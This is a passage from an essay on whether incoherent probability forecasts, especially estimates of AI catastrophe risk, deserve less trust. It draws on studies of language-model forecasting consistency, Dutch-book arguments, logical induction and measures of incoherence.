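Incoherence and inaccuracy are clearly linked overall, but the strength of the link varies a lot between checks. The check based on the law of total probability, which the example forecaster violates, was almost useless for predicting accuracy on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few forecasters, and that some of the correlation arises because better models are better at everything.

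They then tried to make a model more accurate by making it more consistent. They asked it extra questions related to the original one, found the coherent set of answers that would win the most in bets against the model's own, and used that set's answer to the original question as the new forecast. This made the model more consistent on the checks they used to correct it, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks. De Finetti proved that some coherent set of forecasts always has a lower total error than an incoherent set across all the related questions, but they kept only one corrected answer, so the two results are compatible.

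Their models date from 2024, but newer work also finds a link. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that models' stock market forecasts were commonly incoherent, often by a sizable amount, and that more coherent models were more accurate. *The best forecasters agree with themselves* is a study by the company FutureSearch of its own benchmark. It compared nine AI agents on 1,430 questions and found a rank correlation of 0.85 between consistency and accuracy.

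FutureSearch used a broader idea of consistency. Suppose an agent gives 8% to Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine and 7% to Russia invading Austria. Those numbers are coherent but absurd, because they imply that Austria would very likely be the target of any such invasion. A reviewing model found and corrected oddities like this, which improved the scores of all nine agents, four of them by a statistically significant amount. Paleka and colleagues' purely mathematical corrections hadn't reliably improved scores, probably because the rules of probability don't include common sense about the world.

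### Direct and decomposed answers in seven models

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the law of total probability much more closely. Seven language models each answered the same 1,590 prompts, mostly about invented situations. In one of them, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the model has to infer which from the source's past record. In separate conversations, the model estimates the chance that the plant closes, the chance that one of the sources, the *Vigoum Gazette*, is careful, and the chance that the plant closes in each case. The correct answers fit together:

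0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 30.7%.

Because Potash set the underlying numbers, every question has an exact correct probability, and an answer's error doesn't depend on luck. The study measures errors and gaps in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, moving from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as moving from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

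In the table, the "direct" answer corresponds to a forecaster's headline number and the "decomposed" answer to the number her scenarios imply. The last two columns cover only the cases where the two answers differed by more than 0.5.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Correlation of gap with error | Direct answer's error, large gaps | Decomposed answer's error, large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
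| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.56 (2 cases) | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.65 (4 cases) | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.75 (16 cases) | 1.09 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 1.15 (20 cases) | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 1.68 (25 cases) | 1.25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.85 (26 cases) | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.89 (32 cases) | 1.41 |

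The best two models were off by less than two percentage points on average. More reasoning didn't explain the differences between models. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens (units of text) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900 and came third. When a different wording of the same question led a model to reason longer, its answers were no more coherent.

A gap can appear because a model answers slightly differently each time, even if it has no lasting inconsistency. To separate the two, Potash asked some questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". If the gaps for one question are 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, they average to zero and only the wording is to blame. If they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the model is inconsistent however anyone asks. The persistent gap in the table is the square root of

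(average squared mean gap) − (variance between wordings) / 3.

The second term removes the noise that remains after averaging three answers. Squaring gives large gaps extra influence, so the persistent gap can be bigger than the average gap. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap of 0.26, but Gemini's mostly persisted, while most of GLM's came from wording and would shrink if the question were asked several times. However, their uncertainty ranges overlap because the estimates use only 83 comparisons.

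The size of the gap correlated with the size of the error in every model, at between 0.40 and 0.62. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer's error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was 0.1 or less.

When a model's two answers were far apart, which one was worse depended on the model. Gemini's direct answer was usually worse, while DeepSeek and Haiku usually did worse with the decomposed answer. GLM's two answers were about equally bad. Across all cases, including those with small gaps, the decomposed answer was closer to the truth only 39–49% of the time, depending on the model. This is good evidence against always replacing a headline number with the one its scenarios imply.

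### The smallest error a gap allows

Part of the correlation between gaps and errors is a matter of mathematics. Let L(p) be the log-odds of a probability p. Write h for the direct answer, m for the decomposed answer and t for the true probability. Then

L(h) − L(m) = [L(h) − L(t)] + [L(t) − L(m)],

because the two L(t) terms cancel. The size of a sum can't exceed the sizes of its parts added together, so

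|L(h) − L(m)| ≤ |L(h) − L(t)| + |L(m) − L(t)|.

The gap can't be larger than the two errors combined, so at least one error must be half the gap or more.

The example forecaster's headline probability of 15% has log-odds of ln(0.15/0.85), or −1.73, and the 31% her scenarios imply has log-odds of ln(0.31/0.69), or −0.80. The gap is about 0.93, so at least one of the two figures is off by 0.47 or more in log-odds. The gap is also larger than the average gap of any model in Potash's study.

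| If the true probability is | Error of the 15% | Error of the 31% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.21 | 2.14 |
| 15% | 0 | 0.93 |
| 22% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 31% | 0.93 | 0 |
| 60% | 2.14 | 1.21 |

The inequality sets a minimum error but no maximum, so a coherent forecaster, whose minimum is zero, can still be very inaccurate. If the true probability were 20%, the pessimist from the Dutch-book section, whose coherent headline probability is 99.9%, would be off by about 8.3. The example forecaster's two figures would be off by only 0.35 and 0.59.

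Log-odds also make gaps between small probabilities look large. A skeptic whose headline probability is 0.1% but whose scenarios imply 0.25% has almost the same log-odds gap as the example forecaster. But her discrepancy of 0.15 percentage points may matter far less than the forecaster's 16 points for deciding how much to spend on safety.

### What carries over to AI catastrophe

The inequality requires a true probability, and it isn't obvious that AI catastrophe has one. If "true" refers to what happens, the value is 0 or 1, and every estimate in between is infinitely far from it in log-odds, so the inequality holds but is useless. If "true" refers to the probability that today's evidence supports, the inequality works as it does in Potash's study, although nobody can look up that probability. If the evidence permits a range of opinions, 15% and 31% might both be reasonable, like the headlines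 of her two colleagues.

The outcome can't show which number was the better estimate beforehand either, because it is a single event. A forecast of 15% gets a better Brier score than one of 31% if there is no catastrophe, and a worse score if there is one.

In addition, the reasons coherence is linked to accuracy apply only partly to AI. Some students were coherent about the moon landing because they knew who was first, but nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe. People who were coherent about the turtles had calculated the correct answer, but nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from agreed statistics. Careful people who understand probability also tend to make fewer mistakes, and this reason does apply to AI. Care and an understanding of probability help a forecaster combine her estimates, but she can't learn from them how hard alignment is.

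Many AI forecasters also publish their numbers together, often after working through a model, so they can easily compare their answers, as could the 28 students who saw related statements one after another. They may be coherent only because they checked the sums. A contradiction in such a set is probably more informative than coherence, because it would have been easy to avoid.

FutureSearch is more optimistic. It argues that consistency is the best signal available for forecasts that nobody can score for decades, because it takes effort to be wrong and still consistent. That may be true of a benchmark with 1,430 questions, where many forecasts would have to be wrong in a coordinated way. But a single wrong assumption is enough to produce consistent, wrong forecasts about AI catastrophe. People who think alignment is nearly impossible and people who think it will be easy can each have a consistent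 set of forecasts, though at least one group is wrong.

### What to do with an incoherent forecaster's headline

A listener who notices the example forecaster's contradiction has a reason to trust her 15% less, but no reason to think that the risk is lower than 15%. Her scenarios suggest a higher risk, so her mistake doesn't support the view of someone inclined to dismiss AI risk.

He also shouldn't just replace her 15% with 31%. He can ask her for all four numbers again on another day, with the questions worded differently. If the gap disappears when he averages her answers, it probably came from random variation, and the averages are the best guide to what she thinks. If the gap persists, he should ask how she arrived at each number. Until she explains, he can reasonably treat her opinion as somewhere between 15% and 31%.

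The difference won't matter for some decisions. For example, if he would support a safety program whenever the risk is above 5%, both of her figures lead to the same choice. If he is averaging her forecast with other people's, the experiments support giving her somewhat less weight than a coherent forecaster who knows as much, but not ignoring her in favor of a coherent person who knows little about AI.

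### Surveys that leave out incoherent answers

People who run surveys face the same choice for hundreds of respondents. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about when AI systems will have subjective experience. Some respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and others gave years for fixed probabilities. To compare the two kinds of answers, the survey team fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers. No distribution can fit the answers of someone who says 40% by 2034 and 30% by 2100. Any survey that uses this method needs a rule for such answers, and the simplest is to drop them.

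Dropping incoherent forecasters can change a survey's result if their estimates tend to differ from those of coherent forecasters. Suppose 80 of 100 respondents are coherent and put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% on average, while the other 20 are incoherent and put it at 30% on average. Dropping the 20 would lower the mean from 14% to 10%, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

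The rule can also favor extreme opinions. Potash left out questions whose correct answers were near 0% or 100%, because coherence would be almost automatic there. A survey that drops anyone whose headline probability differs by more than 10 percentage points from the one their scenarios imply would exclude the example forecaster, whose gap is 16 points. It would keep a person whose headline is 0.1% and whose scenarios imply 5%, fifty times as much. It would also keep a bored respondent who answers 50% to everything, because those answers satisfy the law of total probability.

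Contradictory answers are also useful to the organizers. If a third of respondents give "extinction from loss of control" a higher probability than "extinction from AI", the question is probably unclear, and excluding those respondents hides the problem.

Excluding people for incoherence is the most extreme form of coherence weighting, and Collins and colleagues' results give reason not to go that far. When they gave nearly all the weight to the most coherent students, average accuracy on the general-knowledge questions improved, but the weighted forecast beat a simple average slightly less often because the most coherent students were sometimes certain of a wrong answer. On the turtle questions, the strongest weights produced less accurate forecasts than moderate ones. Survey researchers can avoid most of these losses by publishing results with and without the incoherent answers and reporting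 how many there were.

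## Whether limited reasoners should be blamed for incoherence

A survey team that drops incoherent answers treats incoherence as a fault serious enough to disqualify a person. But if the team applied the rules of probability strictly, it would have to drop everybody, because full coherence requires certainty about every truth of logic and mathematics, as well as probabilities that add up correctly.

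### Logical omniscience

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but the first exception could be larger. A mathematician without a proof might sensibly be 97% confident in it. The rules of probability don't allow this, because a mathematical truth holds in every possible state of the world. Her credence must be 100% if the conjecture is true and 0% if it is false, so she could obey the rules only by guessing which it is.

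Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues give a stranger example in *Logical Induction* (2016). Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Any statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies this one. Since a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, a coherent person must be at least as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950.

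Philosophers call the required state logical omniscience. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber thinks it absurd to treat ignorance of mathematics as irrational when ignorance of other facts is not. He argues that a person who doesn't know the first prime number above one million is no less rational than one who doesn't know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

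The requirement also rules out an ordinary kind of scientific discovery. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it accounted for the oddity in Mercury's orbit that Le Verrier had failed to explain. Astronomers already knew about the oddity, but they didn't know that the theory explained it. A logically omniscient physicist would have seen this as soon as he thought of the theory. The example forecaster makes a smaller discovery of the same kind when she multiplies out her scenarios and gets 31%. She has learned nothing new about AI, but she now has good reason to reconsider her 15%.

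In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the rules of probability to fit what a person knows. On his approach, something counts as possible for her until she knows it is impossible. The mathematician can then count both the truth and the falsity of Goldbach's conjecture as possible, and keep her 97%.

Hacking's proposal doesn't help the example forecaster. She recognizes all four combinations of slowdown and catastrophe as possible, and she loses 16 cents on the bookie's trades in every one. The proposal would excuse her only if she were unaware that a catastrophe must come either with a slowdown or without one.

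### A standard that nobody meets

David Christensen, who argued that vulnerability to a Dutch book is a sign of inconsistency, accepts that no human can be fully coherent. He still regards coherence as an ideal of rationality, so falling short of it is a defect even in someone who couldn't have done better. Poor eyesight is likewise a defect, but nobody blames the person who has it.

Critics such as Richard Foley doubt that people are bound by an ideal so far out of reach. If people are obliged to do only what they can, nobody is obliged to be fully coherent. Even with a computer, no known method can always check quickly whether a large set of linked probabilities is coherent. A forecaster with opinions on 20 yes-or-no questions may have over a million combinations of answers to consider, and with 300 questions there can be more combinations than atoms in the observable universe.

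Christensen and his critics can both be right, because he is judging the credences and they are judging the person who holds them. The critics also object that if everyone fails a standard, we can't use it to tell who is reasoning well.

The philosopher Lyle Zynda answered this question in 1996 by comparing coherence to the specification for a cylindrical part. No machinist can make a perfect cylinder, but we can use the specification to judge which parts come closer. Garber had considered a similar idea, that coherence is only an ultimate goal, but saw that if people need to be coherent only at the end of inquiry, the theorems of probability constrain very little of what they should believe before then. Zynda's answer therefore requires a measure of how far someone's present credences are from coherence.

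### How to measure incoherence

*Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (Staffel 2015) compares two families of incoherence measures. The first is the distance from a person's credences to the nearest coherent set. The second is the largest sure loss that a bookie could inflict on her, divided by the size of the bets. The division is needed because a bookie can double anyone's loss by doubling the bets. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane developed several versions of the second measure, which differ in how they calculate the size of the bets.

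In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek gives the example of Joshua, who assigns 20% to a coin landing heads and 20% to its landing tails. A bookie buys a $1 ticket on each outcome from him for 20 cents apiece. One ticket has to win, so Joshua receives 40 cents and pays out $1. He loses 60 cents, or 30 cents per dollar of the tickets' $2 total face value. The nearest coherent credences are 50% each, at a distance of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42, from his.

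The same measure can be applied to the example forecaster, whose 16-cent loss came from tickets with a total face value of $3.30. That is 4.8 cents per dollar, but the bookie can do better by leaving out the ticket on catastrophe given a slowdown:

- She sells him a $1 ticket on catastrophe for $0.15.
- She buys a $1 ticket on catastrophe given no slowdown for $0.40.
- She sells him a ticket that pays $0.40 if there is a slowdown, for $0.12.

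She now loses at least 13 cents on tickets worth $2.40, or 5.4 cents per dollar. Joshua is more than five times as incoherent by this measure.

### Why moving closer to coherence doesn't always help

Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* argues that people who can't be fully rational still benefit from being less irrational, because their credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. She and Glauber De Bona showed that moving one's credences in a straight line toward the nearest coherent set guarantees both a smaller error and a smaller sure loss, given suitable measures of each. Joshua can get this guarantee by raising both his credences equally, but not by taking other routes to coherence.

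| Joshua's credences in heads and tails | Sure loss per dollar | Squared error if heads | Squared error if tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 30 cents | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 35% and 35% | 15 cents | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% and 10% | 0 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 20% and 80% | 0 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

If he went to 90% and 10%, he would be perfectly coherent, but his error would more than double if the coin landed tails.

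Even the guaranteed route is wrong for someone with good evidence, as with the forecaster who wrote 0.5 by mistake. Konek's Joshua knows that the coin lands heads only 20% of the time, so he should go to 20% for heads and 80% for tails. His expected error would then be 0.20 × 1.28 + 0.80 × 0.08 = 0.32, compared with 0.50 if he went to 50% for each.

The guaranteed route can also lead him to a worse decision. Suppose he can choose between a safe option, which pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and a risky one, which loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. With his original 20% for heads, he values the risky option at 4.6 and the safe one at 3.8, so he correctly takes the risky one. If he raises his credence in heads to 50%, he takes the safe option and gives up 0.8 on average, though bookies can no longer exploit him. As Konek acknowledges, Staffel doesn't offer her theory as advice about which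 credences a particular person should change.

*Approximate Coherentism and Luck* argues, according to its 2022 abstract, that people who update in the standard Bayesian way can become less coherent as they learn. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to a serious AI accident followed by catastrophe and 1% to a serious accident without one, but 3% to a serious accident overall. She is off by only one percentage point. Then the accident happens. If she divides each of the first two numbers by 3%, she gets about 33% for each, and her probabilities add up to only about 67%. If she divides by their sum, 2%, she gets 50% for each.

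De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, note that the standard updating rule isn't defined for someone who starts out incoherent, and propose a requirement for updating plans that covers such people too. The example also shows why a small mismatch about a rare event can be harmful. It may look like rounding today but leave the forecaster without a usable estimate if the event occurs.

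### What logical induction asks of a limited reasoner

Measures of incoherence compare a person with an ideal that doesn't account for how long thinking takes. *Logical Induction*, which Nate Soares co-wrote, instead sets a standard for a reasoner who is still working things out. In the paper, a slow process, such as a community of mathematicians who check proofs, adds to a list of proved statements every day. The reasoner's credence in each mathematical statement is the price at which traders can buy or sell a share that pays $1 if the statement is true.

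At any time, a trader's holdings have several possible values, depending on which unproved statements turn out to be true. A trader exploits the reasoner if these possible values never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Her possible losses stop growing once the proof appears, and she then gains 50 cents a day.

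A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. Suppose mathematicians prove that at least one of two statements is true, but neither can be proved on its own. If the reasoner prices one at 20 cents and the other at 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5. Together, the shares must be worth at least $10.

Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit its prices. A strategy is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its trades for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. This standard protects the reasoner only against bookies with limited time to think, whereas the ordinary Dutch-book standard protects it against every possible bookie, including ones who know all of mathematics.

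The paper proves that a computer program can meet the standard and that the program's prices become coherent in the limit. The prices also come to reflect many patterns long before those patterns are proved. For instance, if nobody can efficiently predict the late digits of π, the program learns to assign a probability of about 10% to each such digit being a 7.

The prices can still be incoherent at any particular time, because traders count as exploiting them only if their gains are unlimited. If the prices are absurd for a million days and sensible afterward, traders can win only a finite amount from the absurd prices. On any finite number of days, a logical inductor could assign probability 1 to a program outputting 0 and also probability 1 to it outputting 1. The theory doesn't usefully limit how long such mistakes last, and its inventors call their algorithm "theoretically interesting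 but ultimately impractical".

Logical induction is about mathematics, not AI forecasts, but it suggests that repeated incoherence is worse than a single lapse. The example forecaster's four numbers cost her 16 cents once. If she published a new set with the same gap every month and never learned from it, a trader who could only add and multiply would make unlimited money over time.

### Why limited minds contradict themselves

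Psychologists have tried to explain incoherence as a side effect of sensible thinking. In 2020 Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed that people estimate a probability by calling examples to mind and counting them. Suppose a forecaster imagines ten futures and AI causes a catastrophe in none of them. Ten futures are too few to justify answering 0%, so on their model she moves her answer toward 50%. For example, she could add one future with a catastrophe and one without to the count, which turns 0 out of 10 into 1 out of 12, or about 8%.

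This correction can make answers more accurate across many kinds of questions, but it also makes her overestimate rare events and give probabilities that don't add up. If three separate routes to catastrophe each occur in 4% of the futures she might imagine, she will on average put each at (0.4 + 1)/12, or 11.7%, for a total of 35%. But if she is asked for the chance that any of the three occurs, her average answer will be (1.2 + 1)/12, or 18%.

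Her answers will also vary from day to day. If catastrophe happens in 20% of the futures she might imagine, a sample of ten has an 11% chance of containing no catastrophes and a 12% chance of containing at least four. She could therefore say 8% on one day and 42% or more on another without learning anything in between.

The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo offer a different explanation. They argue that the information a person can use depends on her task. Someone may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt" but know immediately that "dreamt" does. Similarly, a request for p(doom) may remind a forecaster of failed prophecies and calm colleagues, while a question about an AI race may remind her of what could go wrong in one. She has both sets of beliefs but hasn't yet used them together.

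A person may even benefit from using methods that conflict. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* describes a car buyer who chooses the cheaper of two cars if their prices differ by at least $1,000, and otherwise chooses the safer one. Car A costs $19,000 and has four safety stars, Car B costs $18,600 and has two and a half, and Car C costs $17,800 and has one. The buyer prefers A to B and B to C for safety, but C to A for price. These preferences are circular, yet the rule is better than always buying the cheapest car regardless of safety. The paper argues that people often gain accuracy in a similar way, by using different methods for different questions, though this makes their judgments less coherent.

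The example forecaster could have done this too. Perhaps she got her headline number by considering what other people think, and her scenario estimates by working out how a race would go. If each was the best method for its question, she did nothing wrong in arriving at both 15% and 31%. But the tradeoff is between ways of forming opinions, so it doesn't follow that ignoring the conflict after noticing it will make her more accurate.

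### Whether unstable numbers deserve any weight

If a forecaster's answers depend on which futures come to mind, she may have no settled credence to report. Some people conclude that a p(doom) deserves no weight at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower claim, although they compared such estimates to a forecast of an alien landing. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues against using the numbers to justify public policy. It does not object to forecasting AI risk as an academic activity, and it allows that the forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers.

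Their main reason is political. They argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a forecaster whose number leads to restrictions must be able to justify it. They think no one can, because the numbers don't come from a validated method and differ enormously between forecasters. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower.

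They argue that a good track record wouldn't solve the problem. If two forecasters knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a probability below 1%, that forecaster could overstate the risk of a one-in-a-million disaster by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the other was better by the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy.

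Narayanan and Kapoor would object just as much to a forecaster whose four probabilities were coherent. But they also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One reader replied that if the forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident of that either. Their position isn't contradictory, because saying which of two risks is larger takes less precision than estimating either one. But the comparison is still an opinion about conditional probabilities, and anyone who holds it has to put the overall risk between the risk with restrictions and the risk without them.

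The essay does mention in a footnote that a forecaster's "true belief" tends to be a wide range. Ranges can conflict as well, though. Suppose each of the example forecaster's four numbers could be off by up to *e* in either direction. The lowest headline her scenarios could then imply is

(0.30 + e) × (0.10 − e) + (0.70 − e) × (0.40 − e) = 0.31 − 1.3e.

The highest headline probability she could have meant is 0.15 + *e*, which meets the lowest figure her other probabilities could imply when *e* is about seven percentage points. Her numbers therefore still contradict each other if they are accurate to within five points, but they may be consistent if they are accurate only to within ten. By Christiano's standard of half a significant figure, she would not be at fault.

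If she uses this excuse and says that her numbers could be off by ten points, her headline estimate could be anywhere from 5% to 25%, and she can't use it to argue against a policy that makes sense only if the risk is above 20%. That is a good reason to give a vague number less weight, but not to ignore it, because a range of 5–25% still conflicts with a skeptic's estimate of less than 0.1%.

### What a forecaster can fairly be blamed for

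A forecaster who has published hundreds of linked probabilities isn't at fault for a contradiction that nobody could have found in a reasonable time. But the example forecaster's contradiction takes only two multiplications and an addition to find. Mental sampling and separately stored beliefs explain why she might miss it while answering questions on a podcast. They excuse her much less if she puts all four numbers on the same page of a report for a government and has had time to check them.

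The size of the mismatch also matters, and the best test is whether it would change a decision. Few choices depend on the half-point gap between Carlsmith's two products. But suppose a safety program is worth its cost only if the risk of catastrophe is above 20%. Officials would reject the program if they used the example forecaster's 15%, but fund it if they used her 31%. If they ask for her advice, she should check her numbers before giving it.

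She might reply that the sum is easy but knowing which number to revise is hard. She would be right that it is hard, since the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one revision over another. It might take her months of reading about arms control and alignment to choose well. Nobody should blame her for not having finished. If she hurried to restore coherence, she might discard her best estimate, as Joshua would if he went to 50% and 50%.

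Her reply doesn't excuse her from disclosing the conflict, however. An accountant whose books don't balance may need weeks to find the error, but in the meantime she can't present one of the totals as if it were reliable. The forecaster can likewise publish both 15% and 31%, say that she doesn't yet know which is more accurate, and warn officials that her advice on the program depends on the answer. This takes a few minutes and requires no new knowledge of AI.
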